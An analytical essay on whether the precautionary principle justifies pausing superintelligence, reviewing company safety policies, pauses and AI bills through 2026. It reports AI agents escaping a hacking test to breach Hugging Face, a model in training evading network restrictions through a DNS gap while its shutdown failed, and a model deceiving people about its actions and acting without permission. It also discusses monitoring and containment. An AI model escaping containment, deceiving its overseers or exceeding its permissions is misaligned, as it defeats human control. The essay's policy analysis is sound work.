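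Superintelligence meets some of these conditions quite well. Experts' estimates of the chance of losing control run from negligible to 20% or more, so nobody has reliable probabilities. Extinction is clearly unacceptable. In 2023 it was fair to ask whether the threat was realistic, and Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and their "Stochastic Parrots" co-authors said it was not. The threat is harder to dismiss now that AI models have broken into computer systems without permission, though that is still a long way from extinction.

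The condition about gains is more doubtful. The letter's "AI summer" can be used to argue that it holds, because if people can live well with the AI they already have, they don't need to gamble for more. A healthy person in a rich country might agree, but someone dying of a disease that superintelligence might cure has much more to gain. Bostrom's case for an early launch relies on people like this.

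Maximin also favors the cautious option only if that option's worst outcome is better than the alternative's. If only some developers pause, the worst outcome is that a rival builds superintelligence and everyone dies. That is also the worst outcome of building it, so maximin doesn't favor either option. For maximin to favor a pause, the pause must include every developer who could build the system, and it must not expose humanity to another threat that would be just as bad.

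An ordinary chatbot doesn't meet most of the conditions for applying Gardiner's version of the principle. Companies can measure how often it gives wrong answers, its benefits are worth having, and people can usually tolerate the worst outcomes. Gardiner's version therefore gives no reason to demand the same proof from the chatbot's maker.

Some philosophers doubt that Gardiner's repair achieves much. *There is no core to precaution* argues that no single rule captures what people mean by precaution, and that a few practices from navigation match their intuitions better. In *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*, Steel objects that Gardiner's conditions make the decision too easy, because almost any sensible rule will recommend a precaution that requires giving up almost nothing and is certain to prevent a catastrophe. A pause on superintelligence would require giving up a lot and might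 not work, so the difficult question is what to do when the conditions hold only partly.

### Steel's test of consistency

Daniel Steel, also a philosopher, begins with the critics' dilemma that the precautionary principle is trivial if it only means that uncertainty is no excuse for inaction, and contradicts itself if it means more. The charge of triviality is a little unfair. Sunstein cites a survey in which nearly a fifth of Americans wanted no costly action on global warming until people were sure it was a problem, so some people don't accept even the weak version. Steel concentrates on the contradiction and thinks the usual ways of avoiding it fail.

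One option is to ignore any threat that lacks a minimum amount of evidence. This would rule out far-fetched objections to a pause, but there is about as much evidence for the danger from careless rivals as for the danger from careful companies. If the danger from careful companies meets the minimum, the danger from careless rivals probably does too.

Another way to apply the standard is to consider only the danger at hand. A surgeon who gives a patient antibiotics before an operation is guarding against infection, so on this view the surgeon can set aside the risk of breeding resistant bacteria. Steel sees no good reason to ignore a serious side effect just because it belongs to a different topic. For the same reason, a government planning a pause can't ignore its rivals.

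Some philosophers appeal instead to the idea that doing harm is worse than failing to prevent it. Steel replies that imposing a regulation is an action, so any harm the regulation causes is harm the government has done. The letter asked companies to pause voluntarily and governments to step in only if they didn't. A company that decides not to train a model is only holding back, but a government that forbids the training is acting and is responsible for the results.

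Steel's solution is to make the precaution proportionate to the threat, which he breaks down into two requirements. Consistency means that the version of the principle used to justify a precaution must not also recommend against it. Efficiency means that people should prefer the less costly of the precautions that pass this test. He lets people adjust how much evidence triggers the principle, how bad the harm must be and what precaution follows, as long as the result is consistent. If no version could recommend the invasion of Iraq without also recommending against it, the principle can't justify the invasion.

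Under one version of the standard, governments should restrict an activity if scientists can describe a plausible way for it to cause human extinction. This supports restrictions on superintelligence, provided that the mechanisms researchers have described are plausible enough. But if only American companies have to stop and a foreign rival is close behind them, the rival could lose control of its own system and cause extinction in the same way, so the same standard would also count against the restriction. If every capable developer has to stop and inspectors can check that they have, the restriction avoids that risk and meets the standard.

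The harm condition has to be severe for this to work. If it covered any activity that might kill a million people, it would rule out the pause as well, because more people than that could die waiting for cures. Limiting it to extinction avoids the contradiction, since most deaths during a delay don't threaten humanity's survival. But opponents can also write a consistent version, such as a rule against anything that might let a hostile government dominate the world. That rule could forbid a pause while allowing their own country to build. Steel's test exposes contradictions, but both versions pass it, so choosing between them still requires comparing how bad and how plausible the two catastrophes are, as Sunstein wanted.

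A less burdensome precaution is more efficient when it is sufficient. For most AI models, a developer could train in stages on isolated computers and limit who uses the result, which is much less burdensome than not building the model. The letter's only precaution is to wait. Its standard requires less confidence to end the wait when the threat is milder, but doesn't offer a milder restriction.

As written, the standard meets neither Steel's conditions nor Gardiner's. It covers every powerful AI system, not only those that could cause a catastrophe, and it leaves out what would be lost by waiting and what happens if someone else builds the system first. A narrower standard could meet Steel's conditions, and come close to meeting Gardiner's, if it applied only to AI that could permanently escape human control and covered every developer able to build such a system.

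The letter called for a six-month pause that was verifiable and included all key actors, but it attached no such condition to its standard for building powerful AI. A country that imposed the standard only on its own companies would need good evidence that its rivals were too far behind to take over, or too cautious to try.

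## Have AI developers held themselves to it?

Developers have met the letter's standard only in part. In 2023 the leading AI companies promised to stop if their tests found danger. By late 2026 OpenAI had proposed that developers demonstrate adequate safeguards before making models much more capable, and both OpenAI and Anthropic had delayed training for safety reasons, which no company did when the letter asked. But each company still chose its own tests, judged the results itself and decided when to continue.

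The company rules differ from the letter's standard in what triggers the duty to show safety, whether that duty covers training or only release, who judges the evidence, and what happens if it falls short.

### The 2023 policies

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, as the six-month pause requested in the letter would have been ending. OpenAI published the first version of its own policy in December. Both companies promised to test their models for a list of dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. If the tests found such an ability, the company would need stronger safeguards before continuing.

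| Rule | What triggers the duty | What it covers | Who judges | If the evidence falls short |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The letter's standard | A plan to build a powerful system | Training | Unspecified, but not "unelected tech leaders" | Nobody builds the system |
| Anthropic, 2023 | Tests find a listed dangerous ability | Training and release | Anthropic | Anthropic pauses until its safeguards catch up |
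| OpenAI, 2023 | A model still scores "high" or "critical" on a listed risk after safeguards | Release at "high", further development at "critical" | OpenAI's leaders, though its board can overrule them | OpenAI withholds the model or stops developing it |

Both policies covered training as well as release, so they were stricter than a check on finished products. Anthropic promised to repeat its tests during training each time a model's effective computation had grown fourfold. The main difference from the letter is that these policies required evidence of safety only after a test had found signs of danger, while the letter required it from the start.

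Suppose 100 out of 1,000 new models have a catastrophic ability, and a company's tests detect 80 of them. The company goes ahead with the other 920, of which 20, or one in 46, are dangerous. Under the 2023 policies, a clean test is enough to continue. Under the letter's standard, the company would also have to show that the remaining risk was manageable, and a one-in-46 chance of catastrophe plainly isn't.

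### "Pauses done right"

Evan Hubinger, who already worked at Anthropic, called policies of this kind "pauses done right" in October 2023. There is a good case for that description, because a conditional policy, unlike a fixed-length pause, tells a company when to stop and what it must do before it resumes. Companies will also agree more readily to stop if a danger appears than to stop immediately, and they can keep building harmless models in the meantime.

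Simeon Campos, who founded the nonprofit SaferAI, replied the same month that the policies were "risk management done wrong", partly because they didn't state how much risk was acceptable. Miotti objected that the policies let a company continue by default, which reverses the burden of proof. A year after the letter, the Future of Life Institute complained that the companies had sped up instead of pausing. That complaint was about the companies' conduct rather than the policies, but it fits Miotti's point, since a company that may continue until a test fails will usually continue.

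Hubinger's side has the better argument if conditional pauses are compared with the six-month pause, but the critics do if the comparison is with the letter's standard. Either way, a conditional pause is worth something only if the company keeps its promise when the condition is met and stopping has become expensive.

### Anthropic drops its pledge

Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026. Earlier versions had committed it to pause if it lacked adequate safeguards, whatever its rivals did. Semafor reported that under the new version, Anthropic would no longer pause if it didn't have a significant lead over a competitor. The company promised instead to publish safety plans and reports on its models' risks.

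OpenAI had already adopted a similar exception. The April 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework* lets the company relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. The framework tracks risks from biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI that improves itself.

These exceptions make sense if a company cares only about the total danger, because stopping may let a careless rival take the lead. But a rival's progress is not evidence of whether Anthropic's own model is safe. Under the February policy, Anthropic could conclude that it lacked adequate safeguards, see that a competitor was close, and continue anyway. The letter's standard has no such exception. The exception also applies when the race is tightest, which is when companies are under the most pressure to cut corners.

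### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of its AI agents, models that use software tools to carry out tasks on their own. Some escaped the test and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. They used stolen credentials and a previously unknown weakness in Hugging Face's servers, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found that about 700 of roughly 1,200 agents had joined the attack.

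The breach hurt nobody and did little economic damage. But Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, warned that a more capable swarm with similar motives could do catastrophic damage. He feared that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm might be able to take over the entire internet. He also urged all leading developers to act as though the breach had happened to them.

On 18 August OpenAI announced that it was slowing down. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* attributes the decision to the breach and to early evidence that the company's next model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level for cyberattacks in its own framework. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported that the company was moving resources towards safety. OpenAI stopped some training for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August.

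OpenAI classed the finished GPT-6 Astra as Critical on 1 September and began releasing it two days later, in a version that refuses advanced hacking requests. OpenAI's framework allows such a release if the safeguards are good enough, and the company decided that they were.

### The September escape

In the next incident, on 20 September, a model in training had to identify a person mentioned in a blog, using only stored copies of web pages. When its searches failed, it looked for ways around its network restrictions and reached a public chatbot through a gap in the filtering of DNS, the system that turns website names into numerical addresses. It tested the chatbot with a simple question about France, then sent 18 requests for help with its task.

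OpenAI had prepared a safety case for this kind of training. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Pauses Training, Tool-Use Of Top AI Models* quotes the company as saying that it had assumed the model couldn't reach the live internet, and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. The first assumption was wrong. Monitoring did flag the behavior within 15 minutes, and a person began to review it three minutes later, according to Exame's *OpenAI reforça isolamento de IAs após acesso indevido à internet* (2026). But the automatic shutdown failed, and the run continued for about two and a half hours.

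OpenAI stopped that run and then paused all other training, evaluation and tool use by its most capable models. Before resuming, it required itself to confirm that the gap was closed and to do more red-teaming, in which people or AI agents attack a system to find its weaknesses. This is closer to the letter's standard than anything in the 2023 policies, because training stayed off until the company had evidence. But the conditions were about containing the models, so OpenAI could meet them without showing that the models had become less likely to try to escape.

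### Safety cases before training

On 28 September, with the pause still in force, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed a general rule that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning run on their most advanced models. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behaviour that earns high scores. Ideally the documentation would amount to a safety case, but OpenAI called this "an aspirational north star" and conceded that AI developers would struggle to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power.

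Some of the proposed safeguards directly address that summer's failures. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes alerts that would automatically pause a training run and records that agents couldn't alter to hide their actions. Developers would also avoid rewarding a model for cheating. They would track how often it recognises a test, and couldn't proceed if that rate exceeded set limits. The programs that score a model would not see its written reasoning, because penalising it for revealing a bad plan might teach it to leave the plan out.

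This rule has a much better trigger than the 2023 policies. The developer has to supply documentation for every such run, whether or not a test has found anything. But the guidelines don't cover pretraining, the long initial stage in which a model learns to predict text, before any reinforcement learning. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, thinks hard-to-predict new abilities come from pretraining, while later training mostly draws them out. A developer could therefore create a dangerous model before it had to write any safety case.

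Starting later is defensible, because a freshly pretrained model mostly continues text and has few chances to do harm until developers let it use tools and pursue goals. But thieves could steal it, and a company that had just spent a fortune on pretraining would be reluctant to conclude that it should stop.

The same day, news broke that OpenAI had cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. The model was more deceptive than GPT-6 Astra about which actions it had taken, and it went ahead with tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside services when this might be unsafe. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, Mowshowitz praised the company for cancelling the release and being open about it. Altman called the decision fairly normal, since the model wouldn't have been good for users.

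The cancellation shows that OpenAI would give up a product after bad test results, at least when the previous model was less than a month old. The decision fits the 2023 policies better than the letter's standard, because OpenAI built the model before it found the problem. The company also hoped to use the same base model, the product of pretraining, for later versions of GPT-6.

### How OpenAI decided to resume

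OpenAI resumed training on 1 October, after an 11-day pause, and described its evidence on 23 October. Teams of its AI agents had tried to break out of their restricted environments, using code and hints that researchers supplied. The agents found previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI said it had fixed. One was in Brotli, a data-compression tool that many websites use, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI also added two independent blocks, either of which would have stopped the September escape.

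OpenAI says it met both of its conditions. Using AI agents as attackers was sensible, since people may no longer be as good as the models at finding ways out. But the list of flaws is ambiguous evidence, because it shows both that the attackers were skilful and that the system had many flaws. The system's safety depends on how many they missed.

Developers can roughly estimate how many flaws remain undiscovered by having two teams search separately. Suppose each team finds 10 flaws, and 5 of them are the same. Each team has then found half of what the other found, which suggests that each finds about half of all the flaws. That puts the total at about 20, of which the teams have found 15 and missed 5. The true total is probably higher, because a flaw that is hard for one team to find is likely to be hard for the other. A regulator would learn more from an estimate like this than from a list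 of repairs. The model in training may also become better at finding flaws than the agents that tested its containment.

Exame points out that OpenAI itself decided the protections were sufficient, and that it admitted future models might find other gaps. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had reviewed OpenAI's internal systems earlier in the year and found several weaknesses, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI told them it had patched everything that affected the safeguards it was using. They reported on 22 October that they hadn't verified the fixes.

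OpenAI made its procedure more general in November. Under its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), a model must pass a safety review before it moves from research to employee use, and again before public release. OpenAI trains its most advanced models without live internet access and relies mainly on containment and monitoring at that stage, because it can't yet trust the models' behavior. An internal advisory group "may" review the decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees them. Both bodies belong to the organisation that wants to build the model, though they might well be stricter than a product team. Nobody outside the organisation can refuse permission.

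### Anthropic's six weeks

On 30 November Anthropic announced that it had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes the company's explanation that the next generation required "a higher standard of alignment and security than we had at that time". Alignment means getting a model to behave as people intend. No incident had prompted the delay. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that the company would use the time to improve the model's alignment and protect it from theft, and would wait longer if it wasn't satisfied by January.

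Anthropic's decision to delay pretraining a new model comes closer to the letter's standard than any other company decision. Anthropic delayed because it thought its precautions were too weak, before any test could have found a danger in the model. It may also have done more than its February policy required, since Amodei wrote that American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, and it is doubtful that a few months counts as a significant lead.

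Anthropic was still the only judge, though, and its announcement of the delay doesn't specify what level of alignment or security would be enough to begin. If it starts in January, outsiders won't know whether it met a fixed requirement or settled for what it had achieved.

Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in such a close race, but it is less substantial given how fast models are improving. METR had recently estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that speed, even if all progress stopped for six weeks, the other 46 weeks would bring about 1.8 times the previous year's progress.

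Anthropic also introduced a 14-day wait before it uses a new model to help improve later ones, according to *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* (Gangwar, 2026). The wait gives staff some time to notice bad behavior before it can affect later models, but a model that hides such behavior could easily keep it hidden for 14 days.

Anthropic first sold shares to the public on 19 November, and their price rose 15.9% on the day the company announced the delay. Other news may explain the rise, but this case is poor evidence that investors will never tolerate a delay.

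### OpenAI's proposed thresholds

Hours after Amodei's essay appeared, OpenAI published a statement, *People must remain in control of the future*, which proposes that "progress beyond successive capability thresholds should require demonstrating that sufficient safeguards are in place". A capability threshold is a measured level of ability at which a developer needs extra safeguards or permission. OpenAI also proposes limits on how much smarter than people AI may become. It argues that people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned system if they could no longer understand it.

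OpenAI had moved a long way towards the letter's demand. In 2023 it had gone no further than the vague remark about independent review that the letter quoted. In November 2025 it said that nobody should deploy superintelligent systems without being able to align and control them, according to *Superintelligence can result in catastrophic risks, warns OpenAI* (Das, 2025). By September 2026 it was applying a condition to development as well as deployment, saying that nobody should pursue fully autonomous self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems without human direction, "unless and until it can be done safely", according to Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks*.

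The November statement went even further by applying the condition to progress in general. It puts the burden of proof on developers, because a company that can't demonstrate sufficient safeguards may not go past the threshold. It is milder than the letter because it leaves everything below the threshold alone and doesn't require good effects. Both differences are improvements, since the first would spare ordinary products and the second would ask developers for something they might be able to show.

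But the statement doesn't give the first threshold, so nobody can tell whether OpenAI's next model would cross it. The demonstration should focus on monitorability, which has declined as models have improved, but OpenAI doesn't specify how monitorable a model has to be. It accepts that applying the standards will take "some degree of judgment" but doesn't say who will exercise it. It also sets no penalty, and nothing in the proposal would stop a rival from crossing the threshold without any evidence.

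InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) likewise notes that OpenAI does not specify how anyone would enforce the limits or what governments would do. Altman acknowledges some of this in Mint's *‘People must remain in control of future’*, where he calls the proposal "a high-level idea" and says the details will matter a lot.

In September, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were planning to set up a standards body, tentatively called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, by early 2027. It could set a common threshold and compare evidence from different companies, which would be a real improvement on each company assessing itself. But it would be judging the developers that founded it, and it would need some way to deal with a company that refused to join.

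OpenAI's strongest argument for shared standards is its own experience. It says its September pause put it at a real competitive disadvantage, and that it had to decide on the pause without knowing whether other labs followed comparable rules. The letter's inclusion of every key actor was meant to solve this problem. The problem is also a reason to doubt that a voluntary threshold would hold, since each company would have to trust the others not to cross it first.

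### Measuring a model by how well it predicts text

For the thresholds, OpenAI favours perplexity, alongside other tests. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next piece of a text it hasn't seen before, and a lower score is better. A perplexity of 2 means that the model is, on average, as unsure as someone guessing a coin toss. If the model gave probabilities p₁ to pₙ to the n pieces of text that actually came next, then:

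log-perplexity = −(log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log pₙ) / n

If a model gives the correct next piece a probability of 1/2, then 1/4, then 1, the average negative natural logarithm of those probabilities is about 0.69, which corresponds to a perplexity of 2.

OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by Pachocki, gives log-perplexity scores for the company's own models: about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, about 0.91 for GPT-4, and about 0.76 for a model that began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. If these are natural logarithms, as is usual, perplexity fell from about 2.7 to 2.1. Pachocki expects more transformative abilities at a log-perplexity between 0.70 and 0.68, where perplexity is close to 2.

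Perplexity is an attractive measure because developers can forecast a model's score before they train it, as OpenAI did for GPT-4. A limit on perplexity could therefore take effect before or during pretraining, when the letter's standard applies and ordinary safety tests are of little use.

Pachocki wants developers to agree on a first limit and not cross it until they reach a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI, such as a successor to today's methods of checking a model's written reasoning. This is stricter and clearer than the company's general statement. But PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* notes that he did not set the first limit or a date.

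Pachocki also lists four problems with perplexity. Labs train and test on different data, so their scores aren't directly comparable. The score doesn't correspond to any task people care about. It doesn't measure progress outside pretraining, such as teaching a model to reason step by step. Finally, the score has a floor, because no text is perfectly predictable, but nobody knows where it is. Near that floor, a small improvement may mean a large gain in intelligence.

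A safety limit based on this score would have a serious problem because the score doesn't reflect later training. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, observes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar scores although OpenAI released them almost three years apart. Nearly all of the company's progress in that time came from other kinds of training. A limit set comfortably below GPT-4's score would have allowed all of that progress without requiring any evidence. This is why OpenAI wants other tests too, but a company could then argue about which test counts.

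Comparing labs may be even harder. OpenAI measured its models on its own private code, so outsiders can't check the figures, and an equally capable model from a rival would probably score worse on that code. Regulators could keep a secret collection of new text and test every model on it. They would still have to correct for differences in how models divide text into pieces, because a model that uses larger pieces makes fewer but harder predictions. Researchers can probably reduce these technical problems, so they are no reason to reject the idea.

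A more basic difficulty is that nobody can tell from a perplexity score which dangers lie beyond it. Pachocki writes that it wasn't clear in advance which abilities would appear at what point. He expects more abilities to follow and admits that "we may not be testing for them today". This seriously weakens the case for letting a company continue until its tests find danger. It is a much better argument for stopping at an agreed limit, even an arbitrary one, until people can monitor whatever comes next.

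### Amodei's case against a pause

Amodei also wants developers to slow down, but in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) he calls pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He believes that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that its benefits are great, and that developers can build it safely.

He thinks a pause made little sense in 2023 because nobody would have known what to do with the time. The models were too weak to deceive people or act coherently on their own, and he compares studying their alignment to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He calls today's models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" and believes that an extra year or two spent on alignment could greatly reduce the risk.

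Amodei may be right about 2023, since waiting is worth little when people are unlikely to learn anything from it. But by the same reasoning, the case for waiting is much stronger now, because he thinks researchers have so much to learn. He would answer that they learn it from current models while development continues at a slower pace. That explains why he doesn't want to stop all research, but not why anyone has to train a more powerful model before researchers have learned what they can from the ones they have.

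The worry about authoritarian states is a much weaker objection to a pause that includes China and inspectors can verify. Mowshowitz would like Amodei to say plainly whether he would want an indefinite pause if every relevant country joined. If he would, the disagreement is about diplomacy and inspection. Otherwise, his case depends on AI's benefits and on his belief that developers can build it safely.

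Mowshowitz objects that Amodei asserts this belief without explaining why he thinks Anthropic can do it, or why he would find out in time if he was wrong. The objection is mostly fair. Amodei does describe how developers can lower the risk, by training models carefully, examining their inner workings and holding them back when something looks wrong. He writes that the right choices can make the risks "very small". But describing ways to lower the risk doesn't show how much would be left, and his colleague Hubinger thinks the risk of extinction is far from small.

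Amodei's promise to stop if he no longer believed AI could be developed safely works only if Anthropic can recognize when it should stop. Outsiders could help it recognize this. Anthropic has committed to giving independent evaluators the same kind of access as employees, and OpenAI has promised to match that commitment. Mowshowitz reports that the evaluators have not received full access, partly because the companies want to protect their trade secrets.

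## Have laws, bills and petitions adopted it?

The main AI laws in California, New York and the European Union require developers to assess and report risks, but not to prove that a powerful model is safe before training it. Lawmakers have done little to replace self-regulation, although Amodei wrote in November that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution", a line Mowshowitz found conclusive. The demand for proof appears mostly in petitions and in bills that had not passed by December 2026. Some of those bills are stricter than the letter because they would ban superintelligence whatever the evidence showed.

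### California's "positive safety determination"

In February 2024 Scott Wiener, a California state senator, introduced SB 1047, an early attempt to write something like the letter's standard into American law. The bill covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations, about five times what outsiders estimated for GPT-4. Before training such a model, a developer had to consider whether it could make a "positive safety determination", meaning that it could "reasonably exclude the possibility" that the model would have, or come close to having, a hazardous capability such as helping someone build a weapon that causes mass casualties.

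A developer that couldn't make the determination could still train the model under supervision, but it had to protect the model from theft, be able to shut it down completely and follow a written safety plan. Proof of safety therefore exempted a developer from some duties but wasn't required before training. The developer judged its own evidence, though it had to certify the result to a new state office under penalty of perjury.

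Legislators dropped the determination before they passed the bill in August 2024. The final version would have required developers to take "reasonable care" to prevent "unreasonable risks" of critical harm, barred them from releasing a model that posed such a risk, and required a yearly outside audit. This changed who would lose if the evidence was inconclusive. A developer that is unsure about its model can't rule out a danger, so it could not have made the determination. Under the final version, the state's attorney general would have had to show in court that the risk was unreasonable.

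Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public a "false sense of security" about smaller ones, and that it ignored whether a model was used in a risky setting. His point about small models has some merit, but it supports adding rules for them rather than leaving large models without any.

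### Laws that require disclosure

A year later Newsom signed SB 53, also by Wiener, which took effect in January 2026. A developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. It must also publish a summary of its risk assessment when it releases a new frontier model, and report serious incidents to the state. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

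SB 53 does not require a developer to prove safety. The developer decides how much risk is acceptable, and it breaks the law if it misleads the public or ignores its own plan. A company could in principle publish a plan that tolerated a 1% chance of catastrophe, follow it and comply. Mowshowitz complains that Anthropic has written one framework for SB 53 but really uses another, its Responsible Scaling Policy. Disclosure still has some value because outsiders can criticise a bad plan only if they can read it.

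New York's legislature went further in June 2025, when it passed a version of the RAISE Act that prohibited developers from releasing a frontier model if that would create "an unreasonable risk of critical harm". Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Act in December 2025 after legislators agreed to amendments that removed the prohibition and brought the rest close to California's law. It takes effect in January 2027. As in California, the developer has to describe its precautions and report incidents, but nobody has to approve the model.

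The federal government has moved in the other direction. Executive Order 14409 rules out mandatory licensing before companies release new models, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*.

### The European Union's power to withdraw a model

The EU's AI Act gives the European Commission stronger powers. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its developer trained it with more than 10^25 operations. The developer must notify the Commission, test the model, reduce the risks, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents. These duties took effect in August 2025, and the Commission's power to enforce them began a year later. The Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and can require it to "restrict the making available on the market,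 withdraw or recall the model".

The Commission can therefore stop a model, but a developer doesn't need its permission to begin. The Commission can order new safeguards only after its own evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern". The Act also applies to models that companies place on the European market, so a developer that trained a dangerous model in California and kept it in-house would be largely beyond the Act's reach.

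The closest match to the letter's demand in European policy is in the code of practice that accompanies the Act. Companies that sign the code's safety chapter agree to go ahead with developing, selling or using a model only if they have determined that its systemic risks are acceptable, and otherwise to stop. But each company sets its own criteria for acceptable risk, subject to the Commission's supervision, and signing is optional. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed. Meta refused, but it still has to comply with the Act.

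### The Statement on Superintelligence

The Future of Life Institute returned to the letter's idea in October 2025 with the Statement on Superintelligence, which calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence that would last until there was "broad scientific consensus" that developers would build it safely and keep it controllable, as well as "strong public buy-in". Miotti points out in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it* that the statement's signatories included Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Trump, and Susan Rice, Obama's national security adviser. Russell, who signed both documents, said the statement wasn't a ban in the usual sense, only a proposal to require adequate safety measures for a technology that its developers think could cause extinction.

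The statement fixes two weaknesses in the letter. It covers only superintelligence, so the makers of tutoring programs and translation tools do not have to prove anything. It also gives some indication of whose confidence counts, by requiring agreement from scientists and support from the public where the letter said only that "we" must be confident.

It also drops the demand that developers show the effects of AI will be positive, which no developer could do, and requires public support instead. People would decide whether they wanted what superintelligence offered, and scientists would judge whether it was safe. This division is sensible because engineers have no special authority on whether people should want a world without jobs.

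A later petition, the "Pacing the Frontier" letter of July 2026, asked for much less. It called on the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", as quoted in AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*. The request is for the ability to slow down, and it doesn't specify what evidence would justify speeding up again.

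### Alex Sobel's bill

Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, introduced the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill in the House of Commons on 8 September 2026. Miotti's nonprofit ControlAI drafted it, according to Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026). The bill defines a superintelligence as an AI system that could seriously damage the UK's security because it can overcome or evade the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police. This definition avoids comparing AI with human intelligence.

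Under the *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, drafted by ControlAI, anyone who intentionally or recklessly develops superintelligence could go to prison for life. A company could face a fine of £18 million or 10% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is greater. Defendants accused of intentional development couldn't plead that they hoped to benefit people or had followed a voluntary safety code. The draft has no procedure for lifting the ban if somebody shows that superintelligence is safe, so Parliament would have to pass another Act to lift it. In this respect the draft is stricter than both the letter and the statement.

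For weaker AI, the draft would instead require the Home Secretary to write precautions for developers, to keep models from getting much better at hacking, manipulating people, acquiring money or developing dangerous technologies such as weapons. Before imposing these rules, the Home Secretary would have to give Parliament a "precautionary assessment", with reasons to think the rules are adequate and restrict no more than the threat requires. The government would have to review this assessment at least every six months. The burden of justifying the rules therefore falls on the government, which should address the complaint that supporters of precaution never examine its drawbacks.

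If a developer broke the rules and the breach had a material connection with the risk of developing superintelligence, a court would treat the developer as reckless unless there was evidence to the contrary. The Home Secretary could also order a company to stop an activity for up to six months, and renew the order, even if the company had broken no rule. The Home Secretary would need only a reasonable belief that a model's dangerous skills posed a material risk to national security, or soon would.

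The draft may unintentionally discourage safety testing. To show that a model is too weak to carry out a cyberattack, testers often train it to attempt one and see whether it still fails. Under the draft, work "designed to produce a material improvement" in a model's hacking counts as helping to develop superintelligence, and it is no defence that the work was part of research for another purpose. A court might not convict a tester for this, but a cautious company might stop running the tests. An exemption for licensed testers would solve this problem.

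More than 70 MPs and peers asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support the bill, but the government replied that it was not the right approach (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). The Commons scheduled the bill's second reading, the first debate on its principles, for 13 November. Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* says that bills of this kind rarely become law and that this one was unlikely to progress much further without government support.

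### The Sanders and Casar bill

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in Congress later that month. It would permanently ban superintelligence and pause other advanced AI until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had written safety rules. After that, developers would need federal approval before deploying an advanced system, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). Offenders could face up to 20 years in prison, and the government could dissolve a company that broke the law.

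The rule for advanced AI is close to the letter's standard because it would require a developer to satisfy a regulator before release. But the pause would end when a government department was ready, whether or not anyone had learned to make AI safe. This condition is reasonable if the department then does its job, since someone has to judge the evidence. However, the department could open with weak rules, and training would resume with no more confidence in AI's safety than before.

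The pause would also apply to smaller models than the letter's. The House bill covers systems trained with at least 10^25 operations, according to The Standard. That is half of what outside estimates give for GPT-4's training. Nobody could train, modify or fine-tune these systems during the pause. Read literally, that ban would stop a company from retraining a model to remove a dangerous flaw.

The definition of superintelligence causes more trouble. Sanders and Casar's summary of their bill, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, includes any system that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that could easily be modified to do so. Many people would say the best models of 2026 already fit that description. HK01's *美國民主黨擬推法案永久禁超級AI 違規比照核武級可囚20年* adds that the bill would ban systems with certain warning signs, including the ability to carry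 out unauthorised cyberattacks. OpenAI's agents had carried out such attacks in July.

Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'superintelligence' ban would criminalize today's AI* (2026) objects that, by the sponsors' own account, AI already in use has the traits the bill would outlaw. This is a good objection, because it is hard to defend permanently banning systems that people already use at work. Sobel's definition better fits the danger of losing control, but a developer may struggle to tell in advance whether a model will meet it.

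Both versions of the bill were still in committee in November. They will lapse when the new Congress begins in January 2027, so the sponsors would have to reintroduce them.

### Amodei's fifth principle

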